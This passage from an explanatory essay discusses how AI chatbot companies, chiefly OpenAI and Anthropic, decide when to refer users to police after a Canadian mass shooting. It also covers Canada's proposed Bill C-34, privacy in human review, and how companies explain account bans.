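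OpenAI also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and regular checks of the thresholds its automated systems use for violence. Its published policy of April 2026 still refers to "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others," so the main change is in what counts as evidence of that risk. The same month, chief executive Sam Altman apologized to the town for not alerting the police. Turki (2026) reports in *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter* that Eby called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient."

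Looser criteria for referring users to the police will catch more attackers but also send the police to more innocent people. Suppose a company's reviewers investigate 2,000 accounts a year for violent content, and ten of the account holders are really planning an attack. If the company requires a target, a weapon and a date, it might refer 40 people, four of them attackers. If it accepts vaguer signs, it might refer 500 people, eight of them attackers. The looser criteria would identify four more attackers and send the police to 456 more innocent people.

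These numbers are invented, and OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives no count of its referrals to compare them with. Whether such referrals are worth making depends partly on how the police respond. Many people would accept 456 calm conversations at the door to stop four attacks, but they might not if officers arrived armed at night, particularly since some of those 456 people would have written about violence because they were in distress.

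### What Canadian law may require

In June 2026, Canada's government introduced Bill C-34, which would regulate AI chatbots along with social media. It was still not law at the end of September. The bill would require companies to report their criteria and processes for notifying police when a user may harm others, according to JURIST's *Canada moves to regulate social media and AI chatbots* (2026). A new regulator could issue guidance on when to contact the police. GALA, an alliance of advertising lawyers, puts the maximum penalty for a company that broke the rules at C$20 million or 5% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

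The bill would require a company to explain when it calls the police, but wouldn't require it to call them. British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, objected that the bill has no requirement to report violent content (Fraser Valley Today, *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says*, 2026). Later regulations would set most of the details, and in June the law firm DLA Piper (2026) expected the changes to take several years to come into force.

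Robert Diab, a law professor, told The Canadian Press that the bill, combined with existing criminal offenses, would give police and prosecutors adequate tools. Giansante would go further and create an enforceable duty to report. She points out that banks must report transactions linked to money laundering and health professionals must report patients who seriously threaten others. A company that sets its own threshold and faces no penalty for getting it wrong has an incentive to do nothing.

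That is a strong argument for outside standards, but a duty to report could lead companies to report too many people if they risk a large fine for staying silent and no penalty for reporting an innocent person. A health professional has usually met the patient and can ask questions, while a reviewer has only a transcript and may not know whether the user is writing a novel.

Reporting is much easier when the evidence is clear. Platforms can check files against a list of known child abuse images, but they have no such list for descriptions of shootings. Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the first half of 2026, and 12,614 of them came from files that matched known images.

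Having specialists review cases before they are referred to the police could reduce overreporting. Giansante mentions talks between OpenAI and the Canadian government about having Canadian experts assess flagged conversations and decide whether the police need to know. Such a group could compare cases from several companies and learn which warnings had been right, but more strangers would read private conversations.

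### Privacy, association and explanations

The Logic, a Canadian business publication, points out that regulating chatbots involves much more intimate content than regulating social media, and reports that some experts worry about privacy if the threshold for reporting is too low. OpenAI says its reviewers have limited access to user information, work in secure systems and are bound by confidentiality rules. These measures make leaks less likely, but when misuse is rare, most people whose chats reviewers read will still be innocent. A company could further protect their privacy by hiding names until a reviewer recommends action.

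Users also need to know that people may review their messages and refer them to police. In 2025 The Stack described this as something OpenAI would start doing, but OpenAI's reviewers had already considered referring Van Rootselaar that June. Keeping a file on each account is also risky because governments can demand it. In the first half of 2026, they made 146 requests to OpenAI for the content of users' accounts, 620 for other data and 28 emergency requests. That is few for a service of this size, but a file of a person's most alarming messages would be much more damaging than an ordinary chat history.

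Innocent people can also lose access because their accounts appear linked to those of misusers. A poster on Hacker Q&A, a copy of a discussion forum, says that Anthropic banned all five email addresses used on one device. Another says they lost access while traveling in the United States and wondered whether a VPN was the cause. Nobody has verified these stories, and five accounts on one device could also belong to a reseller. A company needs to act on whole clusters of accounts, because otherwise a banned operator moves to the next account.

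A hold on an organization doesn't have to treat every member alike. Anthropic can put an organization on hold for unusual activity while recording that a particular member's account is in good standing, and that member can request a review. The hold still interrupts the work of people who did nothing wrong, but it doesn't mark them as misusers. If someone appears to be in an unsupported region, the company could ask for proof of location before deciding whether to ban them.

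The posters also complain that nobody told them what they had done. Without a reason, an innocent customer has to guess which conversation to explain, and can do little more than ask for the decision to be reversed. In the EU, OpenAI's users can complain through an internal process and take some disputes to an outside body, but they too need to know the reason for the decision.

Companies have a reason to say little about why they banned an account. An operator with thousands of accounts who received a precise explanation for each ban could soon work out which signals the classifier relied on and what to change. But a useful explanation doesn't have to reveal any feature, weight or threshold. OpenAI could have told the owner of the Samsung television which rule it thought he had broken and which conversation had caused concern, and he could then have shown that the television was his.

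A company could also give more detail to people who prove who they are. If each explanation required showing a passport, a scammer would find it slow and risky to collect thousands of explanations, while an innocent customer would need only one. Some innocent people won't want to hand over a passport, so the company should still tell them the name of the rule and give them a chance to reply.
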